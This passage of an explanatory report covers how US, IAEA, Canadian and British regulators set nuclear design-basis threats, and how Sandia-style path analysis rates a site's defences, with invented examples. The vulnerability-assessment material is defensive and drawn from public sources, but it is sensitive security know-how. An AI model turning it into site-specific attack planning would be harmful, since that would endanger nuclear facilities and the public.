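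The guards mainly protect what DOE calls Category I special nuclear material, which covers assembled weapons and test devices, and specified quantities of plutonium or highly enriched uranium in pure or high-grade forms. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a separately organised agency within DOE, runs the weapons sites. Other DOE offices hold Category I material at research laboratories and at old production sites they are cleaning up.

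### The Postulated Threat

DOE traditionally based its DBT on the Postulated Threat, a classified estimate of the terrorists who might attack American nuclear weapons sites. The Defense Intelligence Agency prepares most of it, with help from the security offices of several other agencies, including DOE. DOE had used this threat assessment almost as if it were a DBT. According to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2004), the 1999 DBT had the same number of attackers as the 1998 Postulated Threat.

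DOE officials realised soon after 11 September 2001 that the 1999 DBT was obsolete. The intelligence agencies planned to finish a new Postulated Threat by April 2002 but did not release it until January 2003. Officials attributed the delay to the agencies' other work after the attacks and to sharp disagreements over how large future attacks might be and what resources would be needed to meet them. The disagreement over resources suggests that analysts expected their estimate of the number of attackers to become a requirement, as it had in 1999. Otherwise, they would have had no reason to consider what guards would cost.

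Meanwhile DOE drafted its own policy. Its procedure for new policies aims at consensus and normally allows 60 days for comments and another 60 for settling disputes. The whole process took 21 months. The second of four drafts, in August 2002, introduced the idea of assuming fewer attackers at some sites than at others, five months before the intelligence agencies released the Postulated Threat. Only the last draft, in April 2003, took account of that estimate.

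Until the new DBT was ready, the sites officially had to defeat only the attackers assumed in 1999. DOE added guards, vehicle inspections and larger buffers against truck bombs, which cost each site between $18,000 and almost $200,000 a week, mostly in overtime. DOE's Inspector General found that the overtime left guards tired and short of training. Most sites never tested whether the extra measures would work against a larger force.

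### Fewer attackers than the estimate

The deputy secretary of energy signed the new DBT in May 2003. It described well-armed attackers with paramilitary training who were willing to die and could strike without warning. Sites also had to assume that an insider might help the attackers. DOE left stopping hostile aircraft to other federal agencies, much as the NRC did. But it told sites to consider storing material in ways that would limit the damage from a crash, and it expected designers of new buildings to plan for one.

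Under the 1999 DBT, every site with Category I material had to defeat the same small group of attackers. From 2003, the size of the group depended on what a site held. Sites with complete weapons or test devices had to defeat a much larger group, because DOE thought terrorists would find a weapon more attractive than material. Sites that made weapon parts or stored plutonium had to defeat a smaller group than the sites with weapons did.

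Even the larger group only came close to the bottom of the range in the Postulated Threat. The smaller group was about the size DOE had assumed in the early 1980s. That was still larger than the 1999 figure, so the number must have fallen between those dates. A DOE study of the older DBTs concluded that political and budget pressure, and a wish to keep guard forces small, appeared to have significantly influenced their numbers.

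The 1998 and 2003 versions of the Postulated Threat both cover weapons material as well as complete weapons, but DOE's Office of Security told GAO that it believed the threat applied only to sites with complete weapons.

The office also argued that the estimate described the worst case anywhere in the world over ten years, whereas DOE wanted to know the largest credible threat inside the United States over five years. The NRC's staff had drawn the same distinction between terrorists at home and abroad. But the intelligence agencies, which had separated foreign from domestic threats in 1998, no longer did so in 2003. The five-year horizon was also short, because most sites expected to need two to five years to meet the new DBT, and the slowest would be ready only as the forecast period ended.

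The office's last argument was that the Postulated Threat was a reference guide, not a rule. This is right in principle, and the document warns against using it as the only basis for security requirements. A DBT is a decision, and DOE was entitled to depart from the analysts' view. But it needed a good explanation for doing so, and officials at all levels told GAO that concern about resources had played a large role. Some called the DBT the "funding basis threat".

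### Attackers who do not need to leave

A thief has to get the material out of the site, but attackers who reach enough of the right material might instead try to build and detonate a crude bomb (DOE's term is "improvised nuclear device") on the spot. The 2003 DBT therefore assigned different defensive strategies to different targets.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers need six minutes after the first alarm to reach a vault, four more to complete their task inside, and eight more to get off the site. The strategies then give the guards these limits:

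| Strategy | Typical use | Guards must stop the attackers before they | Time in the invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of access | they might build an improvised nuclear device | get their hands on the material | 6 minutes |
| Denial of task | they might steal a nuclear weapon or test device | complete the task | 10 minutes |
| Containment with recapture | they might steal nuclear material | leave the site | 18 minutes |

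Guards who only have to contain thieves can surround the building, bring in a specially trained response team and retake the material, because the thieves gain little by staying inside with it. If the attackers can build a bomb, surrounding them gives them time to finish it. Denial requires guards to defeat the attackers before or very soon after they reach the vault, and a guard force that is good at containment may be in the wrong place to do this. DOE officials expected any attack to be over before outside help arrived, so the site's own guards would have to do it alone.

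In October 2001 the secretary of energy ordered every site to plan for denial, but the sites disagreed about what the word meant. Some took it to mean keeping attackers away from the material, and others planned to interrupt attackers who had already reached it. Sites without a denial strategy estimated that fully denying access would cost about $30 million to $200 million each. A security official at one site thought that testing alone would require as many as 30 full-scale mock attacks a year. The sites never finished carrying out the order, and the 2003 DBT replaced it.

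Under the new DBT, a site where attackers could build an improvised nuclear device had to adopt one of the two denial strategies. But if it held no complete weapons, it still had to prepare only for the smaller group of attackers. DOE's own independent oversight office objected that sites with and without complete weapons should prepare for the same number of attackers, because the worst outcome at either was a nuclear explosion, and GAO agreed.

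Some officials in DOE and the Defense Department rejected the idea of varying the number of attackers by target. Their objection is reasonable, because a department that wants a weapon to have more protection than a store of plutonium can demand a stricter strategy, or more certainty that the guards will win, without claiming to know that fewer people would attack the plutonium. DOE could argue that terrorists would send more people after a more valuable target, and the Postulated Threat did allow for a larger force where a group thought an important strategic goal required it. That would justify raising the number at weapons sites, but not going below the intelligence estimate everywhere else.

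DOE made the problem worse by restricting knowledge about improvised devices so tightly that some clean-up sites had no information about their own risk. A team of weapon designers and security specialists finished studying every site and briefed senior officials in March 2004. When GAO reported a month later, the secretary had not yet decided which sites, if any, had to plan for this danger.

GAO also criticised the thresholds for sabotage. DOE judged the severity of a radioactive release by the acute doses people would receive, which reflect little of the long-term harm. In DOE's own worst-case analysis, a release at one NNSA site could contaminate several hundred square miles with plutonium and eventually cause thousands of cancer deaths. Under the DBT, sites had to protect against chemical sabotage to "industry standards", which GAO had found did not exist.

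### The larger DBT of 2004

GAO recommended that DOE reconsider the 2003 DBT, Congress criticised it, and DOE reviewed the intelligence again. In October 2004 the department issued a new DBT with a significantly larger attacking force. Sites had until October 2008 to prepare for it.

The sites were still struggling to meet the previous DBT, from 2003. DOE had wanted them to meet it by the end of fiscal year 2006, but its first instructions were so unclear that many sites thought inspectors would hold them to the 1999 standard until then. Neither the 2003 nor the 2004 budget included money for the change. GAO wrote that sites unable to meet the new DBT were at higher risk than under the old one. The assessed risk rose because DOE was measuring the sites against stronger attackers, not because their defences had weakened.

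GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2005) covered five sites outside NNSA. Security officials at the sites preliminarily estimated that meeting the 2004 design-basis threat would cost an extra $384 million to $584 million in total over several years. DOE was then requesting a little over $300 million a year for security at the same sites.

GAO also interviewed 105 guards, about a tenth of the force at these sites. Sixty-five of them rated their force's readiness as high, but 74 said they were not at all confident of defeating the attackers in the 2004 DBT. The sample was random within each site but did not statistically represent the whole force.

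DOE proposed an "elite force" modelled on the army's Special Forces, possibly made up of federal employees. It would need new fitness and training rules, different union agreements, and other jobs or pensions for officers who could not qualify. Under its preliminary plan, DOE would not see the full benefit until fiscal year 2010, after the deadline. The department also looked at technology that could replace some guards, such as longer-range sensors and guns that officers fire from a protected room.

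### Moving the material

The cheaper response was to have fewer places to guard. Every storage area needs its own barriers, alarms and guards on each shift, even if it holds little. A stronger DBT raises that cost at each location, so removing a location saves more than it did before. All five sites planned to consolidate or eliminate material:

- **Savannah River**, in South Carolina, kept material in three widely separated areas and had orders to bring it into one by fiscal year 2007. This would free more than 100 guards and could save over $100 million in upgrades.
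- **The Idaho laboratory** emptied its only known Category I store in May 2005, so that many of its guards could move to the neighbouring Argonne-West site. Officials then had to check whether other buildings held Category I material that nobody had recognised.
- **Hanford**, in Washington state, planned to send most of its material to Savannah River by the end of fiscal year 2006. It postponed the shipments in February 2005 because of limits on transport and because Savannah River could not store some of the material in its existing form. Protecting it at Hanford against the 2004 DBT would cost about $85 million a year.
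- **Oak Ridge National Laboratory**, in Tennessee, planned to dilute its material into a less attractive form between fiscal years 2009 and 2012. Until it did, it faced close to $43 million a year in additional security costs.

Consolidation requires trucking the material across the country, outside any site's fences, and a successful attack on the remaining store would reach more of it. But it is the only one of these responses that removes a target, whereas better guards and sensors have to keep working for as long as the material exists.

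GAO doubted that DOE would finish most of these moves by October 2008, because it had no department-wide plan to coordinate them. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, later obtained an unreleased GAO briefing and reported that fewer than half of eleven sites would be ready by the deadline to defend against the attackers assumed in the 2004 DBT. However, the National Nuclear Security Administration reported that its most sensitive sites had met the goals of the first DBT written after 2001.

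### The easing of 2008

On 12 August 2008, less than two months before the October deadline, DOE cancelled its DBT policy, which it had last revised in November 2005. It replaced it with the *Graded Security Protection (GSP) Policy* (2008), which was also secret. The public learned about the new policy through leaks. POGO's *In the Midst of Nuclear Weapons Site Security Test Failures* (2008) reported, from the group's own sources, that requirements would vary between sites and would go down at some of them. George Lobsenz wrote in the trade publication Defense Daily that DOE had apparently designed the policy so that it could lower protection at some sites if it judged the terrorist threat less severe than before. DOE had already varied the threat between sites in 2003, but the reductions were new.

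Because the policy is secret, the earlier dispute is the closest public guide to the arguments on both sides. The argument for easing the DBT is that a threat estimate has to be able to fall as well as rise. DOE wrote the 2003 and 2004 DBTs soon after the September 2001 attacks, and if later intelligence pointed to smaller groups, some of the money for guards would do more good spent on moving material. A DBT that most sites cannot meet also doesn't protect them, and years of overtime had already shown that demanding more from guards can leave them less prepared.

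The case against easing the requirement is that the material was as dangerous in 2008 as in 2004, and GAO's objection about improvised devices still applied to any site where attackers might build one. DOE also had a record, by its own analysis, of letting budgets influence the number of attackers it assumed. The timing is also suspicious, because if many sites were about to miss the deadline, a weaker requirement would bring some of them into compliance without any added security. This does not prove that the deadline caused the change.

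The case for easing therefore depends on whether new intelligence came first, which outsiders cannot check. The Department of Energy's *Notice of Intent to Revise DOE Order 470.3B*, an undated document that came later, reports that a joint assessment by DOE's intelligence office and the Defense Intelligence Agency had revealed a need to adjust the numbers and capabilities of the attackers in the 2008 policy. DOE did not say publicly whether it would raise or lower them. An increase would suggest that the 2008 policy had become too lenient, though the threat might have grown in the meantime.

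### Back to a DBT, for part of the department

DOE restored the name "design basis threat" on 23 November 2016, when a new order replaced the 2008 policy. The Department of Energy's *Design Basis Threat (DBT)* (2016) has been revised twice since then, first in September 2020. The latest listed version, dated 23 February 2024, has a secret edition and a less restricted one, and neither is public.

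In August 2026, DOE's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026) kept the design-basis threat (DBT) as the "baseline planning document" for NNSA but changed the rules for the rest of the department. Other offices must now make their own assumptions about the number of attackers and their equipment and tactics, using threat findings approved by a designated federal security official. The order's stated aims include controlling costs and replacing "one-size-fits-all methods". DOE's nuclear energy office had already moved in this direction in August 2025, with a security order that gave its field managers much of the decision-making authority. The contract for Fermilab, a DOE physics laboratory outside NNSA, still lists the DBT order alongside the new one.

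The change goes further than the grading of 2003, when headquarters still set each number. It could work well at a site with little dangerous material, where a national DBT would waste money. The weakness is that the same designated official approves the threat findings and the site's security plan, and may also accept the remaining risk. GAO had criticised the NRC for a milder overlap, in which the same staff analysed intelligence and collected the industry's comments. The order does forbid DOE to let its contractors accept the risk, so a federal employee will at least be accountable for that decision.

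### When the government pays

The NRC had to consider what it could reasonably expect from a private guard force. DOE does not face that limit in the same form. It can give guards heavier weapons, consider making them federal employees, or remove the target, whereas the NRC cannot tell a utility to move its reactor. DOE can also acknowledge a gap in protection, and each site's security plan records how much risk the department has agreed to accept. Since September 2003, high risks have had to be reported to the secretary or deputy secretary within 24 hours.

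But DOE also has to find the money to meet the requirements it writes. The NRC's orders of April 2003 gave plant owners 18 months to comply. DOE gave its own sites more than three years to meet the May 2003 DBT and four years to meet the 2004 DBT. Some of the difference must come from the size of the sites and the strength of the assumed attackers, but DOE also set its own deadlines.

Even within the government, the cost came out of more than one budget. At the clean-up sites, the clean-up programme paid to close buildings and NNSA paid to transport the material, while the savings appeared in the security budget. At Oak Ridge, GAO found that two DOE offices had not formally agreed which of them would pay most of the extra security costs. DOE replied that the division was clear to both offices.

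The argument about money also took place almost entirely out of public view. The NRC at least had to answer public comments on its rule, but DOE's offices and contractors commented on drafts of their DBT in private, and for a year the department refused to show those drafts even to GAO.

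## The international method for writing a threat statement

The NRC and the Department of Energy each developed their own method for choosing the assumed attacker, and both mixed their estimate of the threat with the cost of defending against it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body that inspects civilian nuclear sites and advises governments on protecting them, publishes a method that separates the two. Intelligence analysts first describe the attackers who exist, and the regulator then adjusts that description for cost or politics.

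The agency introduced the DBT into its recommendations in 1999. Specialists from seven countries, including the United States, helped write its first full guide, *Development, Use and Maintenance of the Design Basis Threat* (2009). According to the IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2016), a plan for revising that guide, member states wanted more on computer attacks and on DBTs for particular kinds of facility. They also found it unclear what they could use in place of a DBT. The revision came out in May 2021 as *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*. Governments do not have to follow either guide, and neither specifies an attacker. The model DBT in the 2021 guide is a blank form, with columns for armed and unarmed attackers and instructions such as "Insert a number".

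### Who takes part

The government first decides which organisation does what. Intelligence services, police, armed forces, computer security centres, the interior and foreign ministries and the nuclear regulator may all contribute to the threat assessment. In 2009 the IAEA preferred that the regulator using the DBT also write it, because the regulator knows the sites. However, the IAEA wanted intelligence organisations to lead the analysis of the evidence.

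Operators report incidents and local threats. If the regulator asks, they also estimate what a proposed DBT would cost and how it would affect operations and safety. The IAEA's sequence would have addressed part of GAO's complaint about the NRC, because operators submit their cost estimates after the threat assessment. But a country can follow the 2021 guide and still have the same people analyse the intelligence and collect the estimates.

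### Gathering and grading the evidence

Analysts draw on police and customs reports, military intelligence, operators' incident reports, international databases and the press. Because attacks on nuclear sites have been rare, the IAEA also wants them to look at attacks on other critical infrastructure. Analysts should include credible capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated, and attackers patient enough to plan for a long time or to tamper with equipment before the supplier delivers it.

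The analysts then judge how much confidence each piece of information deserves. They consider whether the source is trustworthy and has the technical knowledge to understand what it reports, because an honest informant may know too little about explosives to describe them accurately. They keep this judgement with the information through the later steps. A weak report can justify finding out more about a group but is a poor basis for ruling it out.

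The analysts record each group's motivation, intention and capability. Motivation is the reason for acting, such as money, politics or a personal grievance. Intention is what the group wants to do, such as stealing material or damaging a reactor. Capability covers most of the rest of the attacker profile, along with funding and local supporters. People who hate the nuclear industry without planning anything against it have a motivation but no intention, and the analysts treat them differently in the screening from people who have neither.

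### Screening five invented groups

The regulator next lists the targets where an attack could have unacceptable radiological consequences. Each government decides for itself what counts as unacceptable. The regulator then compares every group in the assessment with those targets and removes the groups that could not cause such consequences. It may also remove groups that could cause them but have neither the motivation nor the intention.

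Suppose that a country has one power reactor and that its threat assessment describes five groups. The groups and all their numbers are invented:

| Group | Motivation and intention | Capability | Confidence in the evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Armed separatists | political; have threatened energy sites | eight people with rifles, a van and a heavy lorry for bombs | high | keep: capable, with a stated intention |
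| B. Foreign-trained cell | ideological; no known target | four people, trained in explosives and good at hiding | low | keep: capable, and the evidence is too weak to rule out an intention |
| C. Smuggling gang | money; no known interest in the reactor | fifteen people with rifles and boats | high | cut: no motivation or intention to cause a release |
| D. Protest group | political; wants publicity | forty people with wire cutters and banners | high | cut: unable to cause a release |
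| E. Aggrieved technicians | personal; have threatened to damage the plant | two employees who know the control systems | medium | keep: capable, with a stated intention |

The regulator excludes the protesters first, because it begins with the test of capability, which the IAEA expected only the weakest groups to fail. The regulator must ignore existing defences at this stage, so it can exclude the protesters because they lack the tools and knowledge to damage the important equipment, but not because the guards have always stopped them at the fence. If the DBT left out everyone whom the fence stops, the operator could later argue that it no longer needed the fence.

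Cutting the smuggling gang from the list is riskier, since it has more people than any other armed group. The IAEA advises caution in dropping a highly capable group just because it seems uninterested. The regulator should consider whether the harm fits the group's motivation and whether the evidence is reliable enough. Here the police know the gang well, and a radiation release would earn it nothing. But people who want money might also try blackmail, so the regulator records its reason for dropping the gang and reconsiders if the gang turns to extortion. If the site held material for nuclear weapons, the gang would stay on the list, because it could sell what it stole.

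### Merging and adjusting the profiles

The regulator sorts the three remaining groups into types and writes one set of attributes for each type. Groups A and B form one type, armed outsiders, and group E forms a separate type.

The regulator assumes either eight people who attack by force or four who rely on stealth, with two people trained in explosives in each case. It does not merge A and B by taking the worst value in each column, which would give eight people who are all explosives experts and all as well hidden as the foreign-trained cell. The IAEA warned against this kind of merging in 2009 because some attributes may be incompatible. Here, the cell probably stays hidden partly because it has only four members.

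The next step is to consider policy factors. According to the IAEA, uncertainty and the need to keep the confidence of the public and neighbouring countries will probably raise the attacker's assumed capabilities, while weighing costs against benefits may lower them. A regulator can also compare the reactor with other dangerous sites, such as stores of explosives or chemicals, to see whether the rules require similar protection against similar harm.

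In the invented country, the regulator increases the larger group from eight people to ten because it knows little about the cell. It reduces the vehicle bomb from a heavy lorry to a van because keeping a lorry at a safe distance would mean buying a neighbouring village. To tailor the profile to the site, it adds a boat because the reactor stands on a river, although neither armed group is known to have one. It also adds a passive insider because the IAEA advises regulators to consider collusion.

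| Attribute | Profile 1: armed outsiders | Profile 2: insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Number | ten using force, or four using stealth | two |
| Intention | sabotage | sabotage |
| Willingness to die | yes | no |
| Weapons and tools | rifles, explosives, power tools | tools already on the site |
| Skill | two people trained in explosives | knowledge of the control systems |
| Transport | boat; van, also usable as a bomb | none needed |
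| Inside help | one passive insider | both have authorised access |

### Dividing the threats between operator and state

A threat that the regulator removes from the DBT, such as the separatists' heavy lorry, still exists. In 2009 the IAEA addressed these by drawing two lines across the range of threats. The operator has the main responsibility for threats below the lower line, which is the DBT, and the state has the main responsibility for those between the two lines. Nobody sets aside resources for threats above the upper line, and the country relies on whatever protection existing measures happen to provide against them.

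This step therefore produces a second list, separate from the DBT, of threats that the state itself must counter. The lorry would go on this list, and the police might respond by restricting heavy vehicles on the road to the plant. An attack by a foreign army would probably lie above the upper line.

The IAEA's 2021 guide keeps only one line, above which threats belong in the state's contingency plan. The government sets the line by considering what the operator can do, the cost and the effect on operations, and the state's plan has to fit with the operator's. The 2009 version made it clearer that no one prepares for some attackers, but under either version, a threat that the regulator leaves out because of cost becomes the state's job. The NRC has declined to fix such a boundary. A second list like the IAEA's would have shown whether anyone was responsible for the two weapons that the NRC's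 commissioners removed in 2003.

### Approval, secrecy and review

The authority in charge asks other agencies and affected parties for comments before it approves the DBT, but it makes the final decision. It then gives the DBT to those who need it for their work, mainly operators and the police and other state forces that would respond to an attack. Both guides treat the document as sensitive. The IAEA suggested in 2009 that a country might also write a less sensitive version for organisations that do not normally handle secrets.

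The 2009 guide left the interval between reviews to each country. The IAEA now gives every 12 to 18 months as an example. The Department of Energy's DBT of 2003 took 21 months to write, so a country on that schedule would have begun another review before the department finished one revision. Certain changes should also lead a country to consider a review outside the schedule:

- an event at home or abroad, nuclear or not, that significantly changes the threat or how people see it
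- a change in law, government policy or international arrangements that affects who is responsible for what
- a change at the facilities that could alter the consequences of an attack, such as a new type of plant or more highly enriched material
- a proposal from a government authority, a technical support organisation or an operator.

In 2009 any "interested party" could propose a review. The newer list of who can propose one omits campaign groups such as the Committee to Bridge the Gap. The NRC had to explain why it excluded aircraft from its design-basis threat after that group petitioned it.

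A review may conclude that nothing needs to change. If it leads to a new DBT, the sites have to check their defences again. A guide from the Nuclear Institute, a British professional body, lists a change in the DBT among the reasons for a new vulnerability assessment. For threats too urgent for this process, the IAEA suggests alert levels agreed in advance, each with a set of extra measures that operators put in place when the government raises the level.

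### When to use a representative threat statement

A representative threat statement is the IAEA's less detailed alternative to a DBT. The regulator follows much the same steps as for a DBT, but less rigorously and perhaps with fewer organisations, and it does not tailor the result to a particular site. Under a DBT the operator designs the defence, but here the regulator works out the attack scenarios and turns them into fixed requirements, for example for locks, alarms and walls. Operators can meet these requirements without seeing the threat information.

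The IAEA advises governments to consider a DBT mainly where Category I nuclear material could be stolen or where sabotage could have severe radiological consequences. A representative threat statement suits targets where an attack would do less harm, such as many of the strong radioactive sources that hospitals and industry use. Even for these, a government should consider a DBT if a known group intends to attack, if a highly capable group's intention is unknown, or if the evidence is too limited for a confident assessment. The foreign-trained cell in the invented example would by itself be enough reason to consider one.

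A DBT costs more because both the regulator and the operator need skilled staff. The IAEA accepted in 2009 that this might influence the choice, but did not think a shortage of money or skill justified going without a DBT where the possible harm called for one. It also listed the number of facilities as a factor in choosing between fixed requirements and a defence that each operator designs. Fixed requirements are easier to apply at hundreds of similar sites, but they may fit an unusual site badly. An operator who doesn't know which attacker a wall is meant to stop also cannot tell when the wall has become inadequate. Countries can combine the two approaches, and many differences between sites are a good reason to do so.

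### Canada and the United Kingdom

Canada Gazette's *Nuclear Security Regulations* (2025) make the regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), responsible for identifying the threats in the DBT. The DBT covers "high-security sites", which hold Category I or the less sensitive Category II nuclear material. Every operator must also write its own threat and risk assessment at least once every five years. It must review the assessment each year, after any security event, and whenever it learns of a changed threat or a new weakness. The operator must send the results to the CNSC within 60 days and then make any security changes they call for.

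Canada has in effect left much of the IAEA's tailoring step to operators. At nuclear facilities outside the high-security group, the operator's assessment is the main source of the threats it must plan for. Operators know their surroundings better than a national regulator does, but they also pay for defences against the threats they report, so it matters that the CNSC sees the results.

The Canadian rules also divide responsibility between operators and public forces less sharply than the IAEA's diagrams do. An operator must have a written agreement with an outside force, usually police or soldiers, that can stop any physical threat in the assessment, either alone or together with on-site forces. The regulations, as Justice Canada publishes them, also count a high-security site's on-site force together with the outside force in determining whether the site can deal with the DBT. Public forces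 therefore help against attackers within the DBT as well as those beyond it.

A country may be slow to change its security rules even after a major attack. According to the CNSC's *Backgrounder on Amendments to the Nuclear Security Regulations* (2006), Canada's regulator issued two orders after the attacks of September 2001 and reviewed all its security regulations, but the amended rules came into force only in November 2006. The United States also issued orders quickly but took longer to make a public rule.

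The United Kingdom has separate threat documents for physical and computer attacks. The public security case for the UK HPR1000 (2020), a reactor design submitted for British approval, lists a paper interpreting both the "Nuclear Industries Malicious Capabilities (Planning) Assumptions" and a cyber design-basis threat. Anyone interpreting both documents has to consider how an attacker might combine the two kinds of attack. The IAEA's model form avoids this problem by putting physical and computer skills in the same profile.

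Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) moved in 2017 from detailed instructions to outcomes that each company must achieve in its own way. ONR's *Security Assessment Principles for the Civil Nuclear Industry* (2022) explains that companies had become much better at managing security. The IAEA thinks operators need this kind of competence before they can use a DBT well. The public edition of ONR's document omits the annexes that classify targets and set the required outcomes.

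### Thin evidence about rare attacks

The IAEA accepts that intelligence is limited and that a defence designed only for known threats may fail against later ones. It responds mainly with caution, by letting regulators raise the numbers in the threat statement to allow for what they do not know. Regulators can also study other infrastructure and capabilities that attackers have not yet demonstrated.

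None of this determines how much margin a regulator should add. In the invented example, choosing ten attackers instead of eight is a guess, and the regulator could have justified twelve just as easily. The NRC had the same difficulty in 1994 with its undefined "margin of prudence". The IAEA explains how to judge whether a source is credible but gives no test for whether a capability that nobody has used is credible.

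Its advice on new facilities is more useful. A government may ask for a new facility to be protected against stronger attackers than the current assessment describes, because improvements cost more once a plant is running. The evidence about attackers is no better in this case, but underestimating them matters less if the building has protection to spare.

### Composites that match no real group

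If the regulator gets the combination wrong, the mistake may go unnoticed, because a composite isn't meant to match any real group and so can't be checked against one's behaviour, as a description of the separatists can. The IAEA replied in 2009 that a DBT is meant to represent the range of credible adversaries, not to describe an identifiable one. That reply is reasonable, because groups split up and learn new methods faster than a plant can rebuild its defences, and I find no better alternative in either guide.

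 The advice against combining the worst of everything also keeps composites from becoming absurdly strong.

Merging can also make a composite too weak. If the regulator had kept only the eight people who attack by force, the DBT would have lost the foreign-trained cell's skill at hiding, which was the main reason to worry about the cell. A regulator can catch this by checking whether a defence against the finished profiles would also stop each group it kept. The IAEA wants each profile to reflect the range of groups behind it, but does not list this check among its steps.

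### Fitting the threat to the existing defence

A regulator whose plants can already defeat six attackers has a reason to settle on six, because every site then passes without spending more. To prevent this, the method bars regulators from considering existing defences during screening and requires them to record why they excluded a group.

Both safeguards apply before the policy adjustment, but the temptation is strongest during the adjustment itself. Defending against six attackers costs these plants nothing extra, while a seventh might mean hiring more guards, so a cost-benefit comparison will tend to favour the existing defence. The line between the operator's responsibilities and the state's has the same problem, because the government draws it partly based on what operators can do now.

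In 2009 the IAEA warned that concern about costs should not lead to "an understatement of the threat", though cost could affect whether and how the state or the operator countered it. The 2021 guide leaves this warning out of its advice on policy factors. It also recommends written reasons when the regulator screens out a group, but has no similar recommendation for when the regulator lowers a number because of cost. A simple remedy would be to record the profile before and after the policy adjustment. Auditors with access to the secret documents, as GAO had in the United States, could then see how much of the reduction came from intelligence and how much from concern about cost.

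## From an attacker profile to attack scenarios and tests

A finished DBT is a list of attacker attributes, which can't be used directly to test a site's defences. The operator first has to work out what those attackers could do at its own site, and then whether the guards would stop them in time. The textbook method comes from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government weapons laboratory. One public account is its *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), the text of an international training course.

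### Target sets

Analysts begin with the harm and work backwards. A reactor has backups for much of the equipment that keeps its fuel cool, so attackers usually have to disable several pieces of equipment to cause a release. A target set is the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss produces the harm. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* defines that harm as significant damage to the core, or the loss of enough water from the spent fuel pool to expose the fuel, unless the staff take extraordinary measures.

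Suppose a plant has two cooling pumps that draw on one water tank, and either pump is enough to cool the plant. The two pumps together form a target set, and the tank alone forms another. One pump alone is not a target set. If an operator could connect another cooling system by hand in time, attackers would have to prevent that too, so the operator's action belongs in both sets.

The guards need to protect only one item in each set. They can lose one pump and still succeed, as long as they protect the other pump and the tank. But protecting both pumps well does little good if the tank is behind an ordinary door.

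### Mapping the routes

The analysts next map the routes to each target. Sandia National Laboratories' *Adversary Sequence Diagram (ASD) Model* shows these as paths through a stack of areas, from the land outside the site to the enclosure around the target. A protection layer separates each area from the next, with elements such as gates, fences, doors and walls. Attackers have to get through one element in every layer.

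The number of routes grows quickly. Sandia's imaginary sample facility has two ways through the outermost layer, then three, three, two and two through the next four, and a single floor vault at the end, which makes 72 routes in. A thief also has to leave, possibly by a different route, so theft has 72 squared, or 5,184, combinations of entry and exit routes. At each element the attackers can also choose between force, stealth and deceit.

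To keep the work manageable, analysts merge elements that have the same security features and leave out layers that give little protection. They usually use an average or minimum distance from the fence to the doors instead of measuring each one. A missing route does more harm to the analysis than a slightly wrong distance. If two areas that look separate in the diagram share a wall, attackers could skip a layer, so analysts must add this "jump" by hand.

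Each element then gets a delay time and a probability of detection. In Sandia National Laboratories' course, this probability is the product of three others: that the sensor picks up the intruder, that the alarm reaches the guards' control room, and that the person there judges it correctly. With invented values of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.9, the result is about 0.77, compared with 0.9 for the sensor alone.

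Both numbers depend on the attacker profile. For example, power tools shorten the delay at a wall but also make noise. Sandia's software includes typical values for common sensors and barriers, but the course warns strongly against using them in place of values from the site.

### Interrupting the attack in time

The method counts only timely detection, meaning an alarm early enough for the responders to arrive before the attackers finish. Analysts work outwards from the target, adding up the delays the attackers would still face, until the total exceeds the response time. The critical detection point is the last place on the attackers' route where an alarm leaves the responders enough time.

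The probability of interruption, P_I, is the probability that at least one sensor or guard up to and including that point detects the attackers. If the detections are independent of one another, it equals one minus the probability that they all fail:

P_I = 1 − (1 − P_1) × (1 − P_2) × … × (1 − P_k)

Here P_1 to P_k are the detection probabilities from the edge of the site to the critical detection point.

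Responders who arrive in time can still lose the fight. The probability of neutralization, P_N, is the probability that, having interrupted the attackers, they gain complete control of them. The attackers may surrender, flee, or be captured or killed. The effectiveness of the defence on a route, P_E, is the probability that both things happen:

P_E = P_I × P_N

Every route has its own P_E, and the site's rating is the lowest P_E, because analysts assume the attackers will find the weakest route.

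In the following invented example, attackers have to pass three layers, and the responders need 150 seconds from the first alarm.

| Layer | Probability of detection | Delay still ahead, basic tools | Delay still ahead, better tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer | 0.5 | 300 seconds | 200 seconds |
| Middle | 0.8 | 180 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Inner | 0.9 | 60 seconds | 40 seconds |

If the attackers have basic tools, alarms at the outer and middle layers are timely, and P_I = 1 − (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.90. If the responders win 80 per cent of the fights, P_E = 0.90 × 0.8 = 0.72.

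Suppose the regulator revises the DBT to give the attackers better tools. An alarm at the middle layer now leaves only 120 seconds, which is too short. Only the outer layer still counts, so P_I drops to 0.5 and P_E to 0.40, even though the fence, sensors and guards have not changed. P_N might fall too if the new profile also included more people or better weapons.

In this example, P_I would return to 0.90 if the responders could arrive in 110 seconds, because the middle layer's alarm would again come in time. Raising the outer layer's probability of detection to 0.9 would also bring P_I back to 0.90. A perfect sensor at the inner layer would not raise P_I, because its alarm would still come too late.

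### Uncertain times

The sudden drop from 0.90 to 0.5 comes partly from treating the times as exact. Sandia's course uses a fixed-time version of the method because it is closer to the Department of Energy's programs. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) presented the original method, the Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, which allows the times to vary and which an analyst could run on a programmable pocket calculator. For each layer, EASI multiplies the probability that the first alarm comes there by the probability that the responders then arrive in time. It adds up the results for all the layers.

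If the delays and the response time in the example each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 seconds, and every alarm reaches the responders, P_I is about 0.81 with the basic tools and 0.54 with the better ones. The better tools reduce P_I by less than in the simple version, mostly because P_I with the basic tools is already lower. With those tools, an alarm at the middle layer leaves a margin of only 30 seconds, so the responders would arrive too late about a quarter of the time.

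EASI produces a single figure for P_I, with no estimate of its uncertainty. *Adversary Path Analysis of a Physical Protection Design Using a Stochastic Approach* describes software that estimates both P_I and its uncertainty by random sampling. This is an improvement, but the result still depends on someone's estimates of the delays and detection probabilities.

### From routes to scenarios

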